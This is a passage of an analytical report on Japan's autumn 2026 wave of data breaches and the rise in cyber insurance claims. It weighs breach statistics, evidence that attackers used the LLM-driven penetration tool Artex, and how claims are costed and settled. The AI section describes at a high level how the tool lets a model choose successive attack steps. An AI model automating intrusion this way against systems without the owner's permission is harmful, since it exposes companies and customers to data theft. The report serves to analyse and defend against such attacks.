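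The reporting rules bring small and unconfirmed cases into the count. The duty to report covers suspected leaks as well as confirmed ones, according to an official leaflet, and it covers leaks of any size if they may have had a malicious purpose. Of the 830 reports in early October, 588 concerned 100,000 people or fewer. ASCII's list includes some very small cases, such as the possible leak of seven records that the sandwich chain Subway disclosed on 28 October. A company in that position must file a report but may have no insured loss.

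Reports also come in clusters. The warnings from JPCERT/CC and NICT may have led many companies to search their logs at the same time, which would make the 16 days used for the monthly projection unusually busy. But ASCII's weekly total rose from 26 to 60 just after the PPC's cut-off, so the second half of October could have been busier still.

MM Research Institute's figures show the same uncertainty. It had counted 485 leaks for the year by 13 October, 31 more than at the end of September, but its total for October was 193. Some of those cases must have become public late in the month, and the institute may have later added others to the first half of the month. Companies can also disclose an attack in a later month than the one in which it happened. The furniture retailer Nitori discovered on 6 November that someone had probably been in its systems in mid-to-late October, and announced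 the breach three days later, according to Head Topics' *ニトリホールディングス最大3762万件の個人情報流出を公表*.

The insurers' figures leave out uninsured victims, but this would make claims and incidents grow at different rates only if incidents increased faster among companies without cover. If one victim in ten had insurance both before and during the surge, claims and incidents would rise by the same proportion. The MM Research Institute survey offers some evidence of faster growth among smaller firms, which are less likely to have cyber insurance. Leaks at firms with 300 or fewer employees nearly doubled in the first nine months of 2026, to 195, while leaks at firms with more than 1,000 rose by 33%. But the survey does not record which victims were insured, and its breakdown by size stops before October.

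Finally, cyber insurers also receive claims for incidents outside the PPC's unauthorised-access figures, such as an attack that halts a system without exposing personal data. Suppose an insurer normally gets 100 claims, of which 50 are of this kind and 50 are for data thefts. If data theft claims rise fivefold to 250 and the others do not change, total claims only triple, to 300. The real proportions are unknown, but this effect could explain a good part of the difference.

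### How many records leaked

The PPC's reports from April to 16 October add up to about 260 million people, more than twice the population of Japan. El Balad's *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص* (2026) explains that the figure is cumulative and that the same person may appear in several breaches. A customer of Times Car, MrMax and Big Echo, for example, could be counted three times. The number of distinct people is unknown, but it must be far below 260 million.

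A few very large leaks dominate the total. In the first 16 days of October, four affected more than 10 million people each and another 18 affected between one million and 10 million. August and September each had one leak affecting more than 10 million people and four affecting between one million and 10 million.

Other estimates count records. Head Topics' *なんと日本は1人当たりのサイバー攻撃被害数がアメリカ以上、2026年だけで漏洩した個人情報は6億件以上* (2026) reports that MM Research Institute counted about 376 million from January through October, including 185 million in October, compared with 49.53 million in all of 2025. David Gibson, an analyst at the research firm MST Financial, estimated that the year's 38 largest breaches might have affected 617 million records. Yeni Şafak reports that other estimates range from 300 million to 700 million.

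These figures differ partly because they cover different periods. The PPC's total stops before some of the largest announcements, including possible leaks of about 27 million records at Ryohin Keikaku, which runs the Muji shops, up to 37.62 million at Nitori, and about 77 million email addresses at the IT company Paycloud Holdings. The figures also treat possible leaks differently. Nitori's number is a maximum, and investigators may lower it.

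The newspaper publisher Nikkei announced a leak of about 1.83 million records on 16 October, but about 1.68 million of them were identifiers that could not reveal a person on their own, Jiji Press reported. Adding Nikkei's records to the accounts and licence images from Times Car would therefore give a poor measure of the harm done or the likely cost to an insurer.

Supplier breaches create another kind of double counting. At the end of October NTT Data, an IT services company, said someone had broken into a contractor's system used to give benefits to corporate bond buyers. The bond issuers and the brokers that sold the bonds then published separate numbers. Mynavi News' *NTTデータ委託先への不正アクセス、楽天証券や近鉄など影響を受けた企業一覧* (2026) warns that these numbers overlap.

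The issuers Kintetsu, Kagome and JR West reported 2,678, 109 and 2 customers, which add up to the 2,789 bond buyers that NTT Data reported. SBI Securities, Rakuten Securities and Mitsubishi UFJ Morgan Stanley Securities reported a total of 1,626, but these were apparently the same investors, counted by their brokers. Adding all six figures gives 4,415, which overcounts this one small breach by 58%. Records at Ymirlink could be double-counted in the same way, because the supplier's total already includes the 346,247 that Bandai Namco announced.

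### The comparison with the United States

Gibson also calculated that Japan had overtaken the United States in reported cyber incidents per head. Japan's rate was about half the American rate from January to September, but 43% higher in October and, on preliminary data, 47% higher in November. Incidents also rose outside Japan. In a Reuters survey of 16 companies, summarised by UA.News' *Cybersecurity firms report surge in incidents in October 2026* (2026), most saw breaches increase by 30% to 100% in October.

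The reversal within Japan's own figures is more convincing than the exact margin over the United States, which depends heavily on the count used. Trend Micro's October total for Japan is 21% higher than MM Research Institute's, and the PPC received more than four times as many reports as the institute counted leaks, over a period half as long. Differences in disclosure rules could easily produce a 43% gap between two countries. If Gibson used the institute's 193 leaks, his ratio implies only about 370 incidents in the United States in October, so his American source was probably selective too.

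The comparison of records is weaker still. Gibson compared a possible 185 million in Japan in October with 25 million in the United States. But Singh (2026), in *Global data breaches expose 320 million people since September*, reports that American organisations sent victims an estimated 471.2 million breach notices in the first half of 2026, or about 79 million a month. Singh also describes a reported leak of 153 million American driving licence scans from IDScan.net, an identity verification company. Counting that leak in October would raise the American figure to 178 million, almost level with Japan's, although still much lower per head.

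## What the evidence says about AI's part in the attacks

Investigators have good evidence that attackers used AI against Japanese companies in autumn 2026. It is harder to establish whether AI made more of the attacks succeed, and nobody has published data showing how much of the rise in insurance claims it caused. Evidence that attackers used AI does not settle either question, because an attack that uses AI may fail, or may succeed when an older tool would have worked just as well, and the victim may have no insurance. News reports often do not separate the use of AI from its effect on the success of attacks or on claims.

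### What investigators found on the attack servers

JPCERT/CC's 15 October finding that attackers were using AI came from examining several servers the attackers might have used. Mynavi News reported that the attackers were also targeting web services outside Japan.

Many of the files on the servers were ordinary hacking tools. According to @IT (2026), one server held Android apps, including some for markets outside Japan, and a script apparently meant to test for server-side request forgery. A second held several apps and files from jadx and Blutter, two programs for taking apps apart to study how they work. Someone was clearly analysing apps to attack the servers behind them, but people can use jadx and Blutter without AI, so JPCERT/CC's conclusion about AI must rest on other traces, which neither outlet describes. Another server contained tools for attacking databases and mail gateways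 but had no direct connection to these attacks, so a suspicious server found during the inquiry was not necessarily involved in the Japanese breaches.

By 14 November, investigators had found around 1,000 servers that had been online since October and were suspected of launching AI-driven attacks. JPCERT/CC, working with overseas security companies, was tracking 600 to 700 of them, according to the Kyodo report *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* in The Straits Times. Most of the servers hosted AI platforms such as Artex, and one had traces of a programming tool linked to the American AI company Anthropic.

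Investigators found AI tools on the servers but had to infer how the attackers used them. The servers targeted websites worldwide. They "appeared" to be looking for vulnerabilities and trying to steal configuration files, and "may have" used AI in the search. Kyodo does not say how many of the targets were Japanese or how many attempts succeeded.

#### Artex

Artex is a Chinese tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A tester normally runs a series of separate programs and decides after each one what to try next. Artex leaves much of that work to a large language model, which can use the result of one test to choose the next, according to Mynavi News' *日本企業へのサイバー攻撃に中国発AIツール「ARTEX」悪用、標的は約20社* (2026). Attackers can use the tool in the same way without the owner's permission.

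Artex's developer published its source code in July 2026. On 7 October, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that attackers had used Artex against South Korean financial institutions. The developer withdrew the code that month. A statement from the project called such attacks "entirely contrary to" its intentions, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese AI tool behind cyberattacks in Japan* (2026).

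GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae, the security subsidiary of the internet company GMO, has provided the clearest evidence linking Artex to the Japanese breaches. On 14 October it judged from victims' logs that AI had very probably been involved. On 19 October, after examining the attackers' infrastructure, it said it had confirmed the use of Artex, according to ASCII.jp's *日本企業を狙ったAIサイバー攻撃の実態が判明 GMO調査*. The attackers had used the infrastructure it examined first to target about 20 companies, almost all in Japan, and nine of them ran websites in the same industry. GMO then found six more servers being used for AI-driven attacks, mainly on Japanese companies. Eight of the companies it identified as targets had announced leaks in September or October.

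Jiji Press's *Chinese AI Tool Likely Used in Cyberattacks on Japan Firms* says all six servers used Artex, but Mynavi News reports that GMO had not confirmed this for every server. Mynavi is more likely to be right because its longer article distinguishes the infrastructure on which GMO confirmed Artex from the servers GMO found later, a detail that a short agency report could easily omit. Mynavi also cautions that the attackers may not have broken into all 20 of the original targets.

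GMO thinks a single group caused several of the breaches. It also thinks the attackers set up a different host for each attack. If they did, the 1,000 servers JPCERT/CC reported could belong to far fewer attackers.

The eight companies in GMO's findings would account for about 3% of the roughly 270 leaks that MM Research Institute's figures imply for September and October together. AI's share could be much higher, because GMO saw only some of the attackers' servers. But even for these eight, GMO has not published evidence that AI found the flaw that let the intruder in.

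Artex may have probed many more companies than it helped to breach. Akamai, an American company that protects websites, saw requests from internet addresses publicly linked to Artex in more than 350 accounts held by its Japanese customers. Akamai says in *AI自律型攻撃による不正アクセスを防ぐ* that it does not know whether these requests were connected with the attacks then under way.

#### How firmly each body speaks

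| Date (2026) | Body | What it examined | Position on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October | NICT | Attacks on the servers behind apps | AI could make such attacks more efficient and spread them to more systems |
| 14 October | GMO | Victims' logs | Very probably involved |
| 15 October | JPCERT/CC | Servers possibly used in the attacks | Use of AI confirmed |
| 19 October | GMO | Attackers' infrastructure | Use of Artex confirmed |
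| 20 October | Government | Victims' accounts | Still analysing |
| 14 November | JPCERT/CC and partners | About 1,000 suspect servers | AI tools present, and possibly used to find vulnerabilities |

NICT described automation by AI only as a possibility, according to Mynavi News. A day after GMO's announcement, Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister in charge of cybersecurity, said officials were still analysing whether anyone had used AI maliciously, The Straits Times reported in *Security firm finds China-linked AI agent behind Japan cyberattacks*.

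The firmest statements about AI's part came from investigators who had examined the attackers' servers. Victims' logs are weaker evidence, because a request to see another customer's order looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. Very fast or persistent requests suggest automation, but they could come from an ordinary program rather than an AI.

Officials had also been expecting AI-driven attacks for months. On 18 May, the National Cybersecurity Office and eight other government bodies warned operators of critical infrastructure that misuse of AI could make attacks faster and larger. What happened in autumn was consistent with that warning, but the warning may have made people quicker to blame AI for breaches that had other causes.

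### Whether AI made more attacks succeed

AI should make the most difference to attacks on systems companies have built for themselves. Attackers could run one ready-made program against thousands of companies using the same faulty product long before large language models existed. In an A2B attack they have to study each server and tailor their requests to it, as @IT noted, and little of that work carries over to the next company.

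Suppose the analysis takes a skilled person three days, and one target in ten has a usable flaw. Each successful theft then takes 30 days of work, which only a large customer database would justify. If AI cuts the person's share to an hour per target, each theft takes ten hours. The attacker can then try many more companies, including small ones that weren't previously worth the trouble, even though usable flaws are no more common than before.

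According to ITPro, Nobuo Miwa, president of the Tokyo security company S&J, told Reuters that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper because it "doesn't get tired". Akamai argues that cost and the need for expertise used to limit tailored attacks on APIs, and that AI has removed this obstacle. Both companies sell security services and benefit from alarm about AI, but their argument is sound.

The rapid growth in leaks at smaller firms gives the argument some circumstantial support, although neglected security at those firms could have had the same effect. Leaks also jumped in October without a matching rise in attempts, which supports the argument if attackers were targeting their attacks better, but not if companies were discovering older intrusions. Another @IT article describes simultaneous attacks on every layer of companies' systems, from operating systems to apps, but gives AI only as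 the presumed reason.

An AI tool still needs a flaw to find, however many companies it can study.

#### What public vulnerability data can show

A November analysis in @IT (2026) looked for AI's effect in public data on vulnerabilities. A flaw in a published product normally receives a CVE number, which is a standard identifier, and an entry in the National Vulnerability Database, which a US government agency runs. The database gained about 48,000 entries in 2025 and about 85,000 in 2026 by October. In the last 24 days the analysis covered, it gained about 590 a day, compared with about 130 a day in 2025.

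AI may well have contributed to the increase in published vulnerabilities. But the count also depends on how organisations assign identification numbers, report flaws and enter them in the database, and the data can't separate these causes. Attackers also don't use most of the new flaws. Between 2023 and 2026 the number of published vulnerabilities roughly tripled, while annual additions to the US government's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited rose by only about 44%.

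@IT also considered whether attackers now exploit flaws sooner. Some private studies have found that they do. However, security companies notice attacks earlier as they monitor more of the internet, so the delay can appear to shrink even if attackers are no faster. The studies also use different sources and averages, and they disagree about AI's role. Official data provide a firmer finding that about a fifth of the 888 flaws added to the American catalogue from 2023 to 2026 were already known to be under attack when their CVE entries were published. Attackers therefore often exploited flaws before they were publicly recorded, but the data don't show whether AI helped them.

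All these figures cover only published products. A flaw in one company's own API gets no CVE number and appears in no public database, so nobody can count the flaws for which AI should matter most. AI could therefore have caused many of the Japanese breaches even if the number of known exploited vulnerabilities had not risen.

There is also no reliable success rate for the attacks that used Artex. Dividing GMO's eight leaks by its 20 original targets gives an unreliable figure of 40%, because some of the eight may have been targets of the six other servers. Judging AI's effect would also require knowing how often attackers without AI get into similar companies.

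AI probably increased the number of successful break-ins. There is a convincing reason why it would, and investigators found suitable tools on attackers' servers at about the right time. The size of the increase is unknown.

### What insurers know about AI in their claims

No insurer appears to have published cyber claims classified by whether the attacker used AI. The Bloomberg report in The Straits Times described October's attacks as "AI-fuelled", but that description did not come from the Japanese insurers' figures. In August Reuters reported that there was relatively little historical claims data on AI-driven losses, according to Business Standard's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*.

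Insurers do classify claims in other ways, such as by the attacker's point of entry. The US cyber insurer At-Bay traced 87% of its 2025 ransomware claims to remote access services, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* (2026). The victim's systems may show how an intruder got in, but evidence of AI is more likely to be on the attacker's server. An insurer has little reason to pay someone to look for it, because restoring a database costs the same whether or not the attacker used AI.

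Allianz Commercial, the German insurer's corporate business, said in November that most insurers were not yet set up to track AI-driven claims. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the company is developing a classification that includes "AI-accelerated loss", meaning harm that AI has increased in scale, such as deepfake fraud or automated cyberattacks. The Japanese thefts would belong in this category if insurers could show that AI had contributed to them.

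Michael Daum, who leads Allianz Commercial's centre for AI claims, called confirmed AI losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". However, Allianz's definition of AI losses also includes lawsuits over misleading statements about AI and a truck crash involving a driver-assistance system, so unconfirmed losses could be large without including many cyberattacks.

#### Marsh, Swiss Re and Resilience

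The insurance broker Marsh attributes more to AI than any other company that has given a view. Meredith Schnur, who leads its cyber practice in the United States and Canada, told Reuters in November that "we could attribute AI to a significant number" of the incidents clients had reported, according to CNA. She based this on signs that attackers were using AI to identify vulnerabilities, but gave no percentage or method for classifying incidents. She also said companies were taking longer to contain attacks, which would be a problem with or without AI.

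In September the reinsurer Swiss Re was more restrained, writing in *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (2026) that AI-related cyber claims "remain limited today". Fabian Willi, a senior cyber manager there, said that AI was amplifying familiar risks without creating an entirely new set, according to Insurance Edge's *New Report From Swiss Re Looks at Cyber & AI* (2026). Swiss Re's database of insured cyber risks represents about 70% of the market worldwide, but data on who has cover, and for how much, cannot show whether a particular attacker used AI.

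The most specific evidence comes from the cyber insurer Resilience, whose *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) attributes no losses in the first half of the year to AI. Resilience found no evidence in its claims of a fully automated attack, or of a vulnerability discovered by one of the most advanced AI models. But it also says that attackers used AI to improve phishing and impersonation, and such deceptions accounted for 85.3% of its losses, up from 17.7% two years earlier. These statements are compatible only if Resilience attributes a loss to AI when AI provides a new method of attack, but not when AI makes an existing kind of deception more convincing.

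One of Resilience's own cases shows how much the definition matters. A client's finance chief joined what seemed to be a normal online meeting, where AI-generated voices of the chief executive and a lawyer discussed an urgent acquisition. The fake chief executive then told the finance chief to wire the money. Resilience recovered the full amount, so the attack may have added nothing to the total for stolen funds, even though it depended on AI.

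Resilience's figures are weak evidence about Japan in October. The data end in June, before Artex's release, and its customers have average annual revenue of about $2 billion. Most of its losses came from deceiving people and only 7% from vulnerabilities, whereas the Japanese cases mainly involved intrusions into servers. A report on the second half of the year would be a better comparison, particularly if Resilience also counted cases in which AI assisted an old method.

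AI can also reduce claims. The insurer Chubb says AI has helped reduce claim frequency by improving detection, but has also increased the speed and scope of the risk. Counting only AI-assisted attacks would leave out the attacks that AI helped companies stop.

All of these companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Marsh is a broker, so it benefits when clients buy more insurance. Swiss Re wants prices to reflect the risk, and suggests that some large companies may need to double their limits. Resilience offers risk-management advice alongside its policies, and in its report it urges customers to invest in training, payment checks and other basic precautions. Describing AI claims as numerous would have strengthened Swiss Re's case for higher prices, so its statement that they were limited deserves some extra weight. But Swiss Re also has a reason to sound calm, because it needs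 clients to believe that cyber risk remains insurable.

The three accounts may differ partly because they were given at different times. Resilience and Swiss Re reported before October, while Schnur spoke after her clients' incident reports had more than doubled since May, so all three could have been right at the time.

### Other explanations for the rise in claims

If ordinary claims continued at their usual rate, the extra claims made up 60% of Sompo's October total and about two thirds of Tokio Marine's. AI could explain the whole increase only if every extra claim came from an attack that would have failed, or never happened, without AI. That is unlikely, because other causes also contributed.

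Many Japanese companies had old systems and had put off security work. Mihoko Matsubara, chief cybersecurity strategist at the telecommunications group NTT, told ITPro that some of this work was overdue for lack of resources. The old systems were already there in the spring, so they can't explain the timing, but they may explain why so many attacks succeeded. Thorbecke, in *First the banks, now a karaoke chain?*, found the attacks alarming for their scale, not for any new AI method.

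They may also help to explain why Japan fared worse than other countries. Experts cited in TRT Haber's Turkish summary of *Financial Times* reporting took the rise since September as evidence that AI had transformed the threat. But attackers can use the same AI tools against any country, so AI alone would not explain why Japan's rate of reported incidents apparently overtook the American rate in October. Weaker Japanese systems could explain it, and so could attackers choosing to concentrate on Japan, as the group that GMO investigated seems to have done.

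A single breach at a shared supplier can lead to many claims, even if attackers' methods have not changed. ITPro links the ransomware attack on IDC Frontier to leaks at hundreds of businesses. Even if AI had helped an intruder break into a supplier, the number of claims would depend mainly on how many insured clients the supplier had. But supplier breaches do not explain the whole surge, because MM Research Institute's figure, probably the closest to a count of separate break-ins, also more than doubled in October.

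The effect of copycat attacks is harder to separate from the effect of AI. Once Artex's code was public, anyone could download it, and news of successful thefts in Japan gave other criminals a reason to try. Withdrawing the code in October did not remove existing copies, and leaks increased again in November. If copycats were responsible, AI made the attacks easier to copy, and publicity determined how many people copied them. However, GMO's finding that one group caused several breaches suggests fewer, more active attackers, at least in those cases.

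Better detection could have raised the number of claims in October, as companies searched their logs and found intrusions from earlier months. The intruder at Rakuten Drive, for example, got in months before Artex's release. Detection affects when claims arrive more than how many break-ins occur, although some of these intrusions might otherwise never have been found.

#### Data that would decide between them

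Insurers could test several of these explanations with their own files. If they recorded when each intruder first got in, they could count the October claims that came from intrusions in earlier months. If they also recorded the supplier involved, they could group claims that came from the same breach. They could also compare the internet addresses in customers' logs with those of the servers that JPCERT/CC and GMO examined. A match would connect a claim to a server with AI tools on it, though it would not prove that the attacker needed those tools.

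To estimate how much AI added to the surge, investigators would have to compare different kinds of attack. If AI mainly reduces the work of studying individual systems, thefts through flaws in companies' own APIs should have increased much faster than thefts through old vulnerabilities in standard software, which scanners could already find. Similar growth in both would point to neglected systems or better detection as the explanation. Investigators would also need to know how often attackers with and without AI succeed against similar companies. To work that out, they would have to count failed attacks, which insurers rarely hear about because they seldom cause a loss.

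## How a data breach becomes an insurance claim

Whether or not the attacker used AI, an insurer has to establish what the intruder accessed, what the policyholder spent as a result, and which of those costs the policy covers.

The breach at So-net, an internet provider in the Sony group, followed a fairly typical timetable. According to Help Net Security's *Data breach at Sony-owned internet provider compromises 2.6 million customer records* (2026), an intruder got into its member database on 19 October, and the company confirmed the attack on 23 October. It shut down the server and blocked the source of the intrusion. By the next day, investigators knew what had leaked and how many records were involved. On 27 October So-net published a notice and reset 54,401 email passwords. It also set up a phone line for customers. A company with cyber insurance would normally be in touch with its insurer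 from the day it confirmed the attack, in this case 23 October.

### From the first call to the investigators' findings

The policyholder starts by calling its insurer, its broker or an emergency hotline. Tokio Marine's hotline is free to insured companies. Calling early matters because many cyber policies reimburse only costs that the insurer approved in advance. If a company hires its own investigators without that approval, the insurer may dispute their fee.

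The investigators copy the affected servers' disks and logs before anyone repairs them. They then work out how the intruder got in, which records were within reach, and whether the intruder still has access. First-party cover pays for this work, which is often the first large bill. Most of the later bills depend on the findings, because they show how many people lost data and what kind. If the logs don't go back far enough, the company may have to assume that the intruder took everything.

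The date the intruder got in can also determine whether the policy pays. Some policies cover breaches that the company discovers during the policy year, while others require the intrusion to fall within that year. At Rakuten Drive, the intruder was active from January to September. If a company with a similar breach had first bought cover in April, its claim could depend on which of these terms its policy used.

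### The report to the regulator

Reporting a leak to the PPC is a legal duty, separate from notifying an insurer. Article 26 of Japan's personal information law imposes it for four kinds of leak, which the PPC secretariat's *個人情報保護法改正に伴う漏えい等報告の義務化と対応について* (2022) sets out:

- leaks of sensitive information, such as the results of employees' health checks
- leaks that could cause financial harm
- leaks that someone may have caused for a malicious purpose
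- leaks affecting more than 1,000 people

The first three apply no matter how few people are involved, and a suspected leak is enough. A shop must therefore report a hacker's theft of twelve customers' email addresses, but it usually need not report exposing 900 addresses through its own mistake. Ransomware can also count as a leak, for example when an attacker has encrypted personal data and the company cannot restore it, according to the official leaflet for businesses.

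The first report is due within about three to five days of discovery and the final report, in principle, within 30, according to *事故報告の流れ* (2022) by JIPDEC, which runs Japan's PrivacyMark privacy certification. The PPC's rules allow 60 days for the final report if the breach may have been malicious, such as a break-in. So-net confirmed the attack on 23 October, so its first report was due between 26 and 28 October and its final one by 22 December. The first report may contain little more than a description of the incident and a provisional count. The final one must give the cause and the measures to prevent a repeat, so it depends on the investigators' findings.

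The main cost of reporting a breach is the time of lawyers and staff. *サイバー攻撃事案報告制度の最前線* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Miyake, explains that victims have had to report the same attack separately to the PPC, the ministry that oversees their industry and the police while trying to contain it, and describes a move towards a single point of contact. First-party cover may pay for the lawyers, depending on the plan, but it does not normally pay the salaries of employees who would have been at work anyway.

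### Customers, repairs and lost sales

The company must also tell the people affected, unless it has no practical way to reach them. Email costs almost nothing, but companies often need to send letters, which are more expensive, to former customers, whose email addresses may no longer work. So-net's leak included 272,215 people who had left its main service since March. Notices lead to questions, so many companies hire a call centre for a few weeks or months. First-party cover usually pays for the letters and the call centre.

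Some companies also send customers money or a voucher, as Times Car did. They do this voluntarily, before anyone has proved harm, so the payment isn't compensation in the legal sense. A policy may cover it as a cost of responding to the breach, but may set a lower limit for it or require the insurer's consent.

First-party cover generally pays to restore a system to its previous state, while the policyholder pays for any improvements. After a break-in, an exact restoration would bring back the flaw that let the intruder in, so the insurer and the policyholder may have to agree on how much of the bill was for repair.

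First-party cover also includes business interruption cover, which pays for lost profit and continuing costs, such as rent, if the company has to stop trading. The payout is less than the value of the lost sales, because a shop that sells nothing also saves the cost of the goods. Many policies exclude the first few hours of the closure.

The attack on IDC Frontier shows that a company can suffer this kind of loss without an intruder entering its own systems. Jiji Press's *ソフトバンク子会社に不正アクセス* reported that 495 companies and local governments were affected, and that a logistics subsidiary of the seafood company Nissui could not process incoming or outgoing goods. Not all policies cover losses from a supplier's outage, so two companies with the same loss could have very different claims.

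### Compensation and settlement

Third-party cover pays for any compensation and for lawyers to defend the company against claims. After the breach at the email service Arara Message, attackers used the service to send up to 7.13 million emails posing as a credit card company, according to Jiji Press's *「アララ」メアド７７００万件流出*. Someone who lost money to such an email could seek compensation, but would have to show that the breach caused the loss. So-net had not confirmed any misuse of its customers' data by 27 October, only eight days after the theft.

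To settle the claim, the policyholder sends the insurer its invoices, sales records and any agreements with customers. The insurer checks them against the policy, subtracts the excess (the part of each loss that the policyholder bears) and pays the rest, up to the limit. It may pay the investigators' bill early and keep the file open for compensation claims. If a supplier was at fault, the insurer may try to recover some of the money from the supplier.

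### What the 2026 amendment changes

An amendment to Japan's personal information law, promulgated on 17 July 2026, relaxes the duty to notify individuals and introduces a financial penalty called a surcharge. According to Watanabe's *令和8年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告* (2026), also from Miyake, some provisions on penalties take effect on 17 January 2027. The main part, including the surcharge, takes effect on a date the government will set, no later than 16 July 2028. The surcharge will not apply to earlier conduct, and the new standard for notices covers only later incidents, so neither affects October's claims.

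Under the new rule, a company can replace individual notices with another measure if this is unlikely to leave people unprotected. It would have to consider how sensitive the data is, who has it, whether anyone has recovered or deleted it, and whether the people affected need to do anything to protect themselves. Watanabe gives the example of a file sent by mistake to a trusted business partner that has confirmed deleting it, which is low-risk compared with a leak to an unknown recipient, which is high-risk.

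A theft by an unidentified intruder would therefore rarely qualify, so the rule should save insurers little on the kind of breach that became common in autumn 2026. It could add costs in some cases, because the amendment also lets the PPC order a company to notify individuals or publish details. A company that wrongly decided against sending notices might have to send them later, after already paying for the alternative.

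The surcharge targets companies that profit from misusing personal data. It applies to certain serious violations, such as obtaining data by deception or giving it to others without the necessary consent. The violation must involve more than 1,000 people and substantially harm their interests, and the company must have failed to take reasonable care to prevent it. The amount is based on what the company gained from the violation, and is higher for repeat offenders and lower for companies that report themselves.

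The surcharge does not cover poor security, so a retailer that neglected its servers and lost its customers' data to a hacker would not owe it for that failure. The retailer could still face criminal penalties, which the amendment makes heavier, if it disobeyed an order from the PPC. Critics in parliament objected to leaving out poor security, and the government said it had to start small and would review the scope after three years.

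Insurance probably could not cover the surcharge. A payout would give back the profit that the law had taken away, so an insurer would have a strong reason to refuse it, and a court to support the refusal. No court can have ruled on this yet, because the surcharge is not in force. Horiguchi and Báo Mới do not list penalties among the costs that Japanese policies cover. A policy might still pay for a lawyer to deal with the PPC's inquiry.

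Compensation claims are a greater financial risk for most hacked companies. The government also left out of the amendment a proposal to let approved consumer groups sue on behalf of people whose data had leaked. Victims can still sue together, as Times Car's customers were preparing to do, but they have to organise the case themselves. Many people with small claims will not bother, which limits what insurers pay under third-party cover.

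### What breaches have cost

In a National Police Agency survey of organisations hit by ransomware, about 60% had spent ¥10 million or more on recovery and several had spent over ¥100 million, Horiguchi reports. Police recorded 123 ransomware victims in the first half of 2026, about 60% of them small and medium-sized businesses, so losses of this size aren't confined to large companies. The survey is a better guide to repair costs than to the cost of a data theft, where the systems may keep working and most of the money may be spent on customers.

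The Japan Network Security Association, an industry body, has warned that a data leak can cost hundreds of millions of yen, according to Báo Mới. That is plausible for a large leak, but it is a poor guide to the average cost.

The Times Car breach is a more detailed, if extreme, case. It cost about ¥1.1 billion, or roughly ¥170 per account, excluding the ¥3,000 payments. A smaller company would probably pay more per account, because an investigation costs much the same whether a server holds ten thousand records or a million.

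### A retailer that loses 100,000 records

Suppose a mid-sized retailer discovers that an intruder has copied the records of 100,000 customers from its online shop. Each record contains a name, an address and an order history, but no card number. The retailer closes the shop for two weeks and sends every customer a ¥500 voucher. All the figures in the table are assumptions chosen to show how a claim adds up.

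| Cost | Assumed calculation | Amount | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 4 servers at ¥2 million each | ¥8.0 million | First-party |
| Lawyers and reports to the PPC | Fixed fee | ¥2.0 million | First-party |
| Notices | 20,000 letters at ¥150; email for everyone else | ¥3.0 million | First-party |
| Call centre | 2 months at ¥4 million | ¥8.0 million | First-party |
| Repair | ¥7 million to restore systems, ¥3 million to improve them | ¥10.0 million | First-party, except the improvements |
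| Lost profit | 14 days, sales of ¥2 million a day, 30% margin | ¥8.4 million | First-party |
| Vouchers | 100,000 at ¥500 | ¥50.0 million | First-party, if the policy includes them |
| Compensation and defence | 200 people at ¥10,000, plus ¥3 million for lawyers | ¥5.0 million | Third-party |
| **Total** | | **¥94.4 million** | |

In this example, the policy has an excess of ¥1 million and covers vouchers in full. Its limit is ¥100 million, the bottom of the standard range that Bloomberg reported. The insurer would pay ¥90.4 million, and the retailer would pay ¥4 million for the excess and the improvements.

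More than half of the total comes from the vouchers, which the law does not require. Only the voucher value changes in the next table. The ¥3,000 in the last row matches Times Car's offer, though licence images are much more sensitive than order histories.

| Voucher per customer | Total cost | Insurer pays | Retailer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ¥44.4 million | ¥40.4 million | ¥4.0 million |
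| ¥500 | ¥94.4 million | ¥90.4 million | ¥4.0 million |
| ¥3,000 | ¥344.4 million | ¥100.0 million | ¥244.4 million |

The same theft can therefore cost ¥44 million or ¥344 million, depending on what the retailer offers customers as an apology. An insurer that knows only how many records leaked cannot reliably predict the payout. It has good reason to ask about vouchers in the first phone call, before the retailer announces them.

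Some of the retailer's other costs would not fall in proportion if the leak were smaller. A leak of 10,000 records would require fewer letters and phone calls, but the investigation and repairs could cost just as much, and the retailer could still lose two weeks of profit. Many small breaches could therefore still be expensive for insurers if each one required a full investigation.

### The breach at Scala Communications

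Scala Communications, the supplier behind Citizen's possible leak, runs i-ask, a system other companies use to answer and store customers' enquiries. An intruder was in its server from about 8:33 pm on 2 October until 8:01 the next morning, according to @IT's *「自社システムは無事」でも顧客情報は漏れる 大和証券約11万人の情報に不正アクセス* (2026). Scala told Daiwa Securities, one of its clients, about the intrusion on 3 October. Daiwa announced the breach two days later and said it had found no intrusion into its own systems.

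Four more clients made announcements by 8 October. None of the five named i-ask, but another @IT article matched their accounts to Scala's.

| Client | Announced | Data that may have leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Daiwa Securities | 5 October | About 220,000 records, with details of about 110,000 customers |
| Citizen | 6 October | Details of about 100,000 people |
| Sompo Japan | 7 October | About 60,000 records |
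| Tobu Railway | 7 October | No figure in @IT's account |
| Orix Life Insurance | 8 October | About 26,500 records |

Scala put the total at up to 713,126 enquiries and was still working out how many people had sent them. The clients' figures add up to about 406,500. The difference cannot simply be attributed to Tobu, because Citizen counted people rather than enquiries, and some of those people may have written more than once.

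The clients also faced different costs. Sompo Japan's records came from users of a dashboard camera service for company vehicles and included driver IDs and driving alerts. Orix Life's included medical information that customers had disclosed, which is more sensitive and might lead to larger compensation claims. Citizen warned that some people might have typed bank or card details into the enquiry form. Identifying them would require searching the text of the messages, which is slower than checking which database columns had leaked.

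The clients had to deal with their own customers even though the intruder had entered Scala's server. ASCII's *大和証券、約11万人の顧客情報漏えいか 委託先に不正アクセス* reported that Daiwa planned to contact those affected individually. If a contractor tells its client about a leak, the reporting rules also leave the client, rather than the contractor, to report it to the PPC. One break-in at Scala could therefore lead to five reports.

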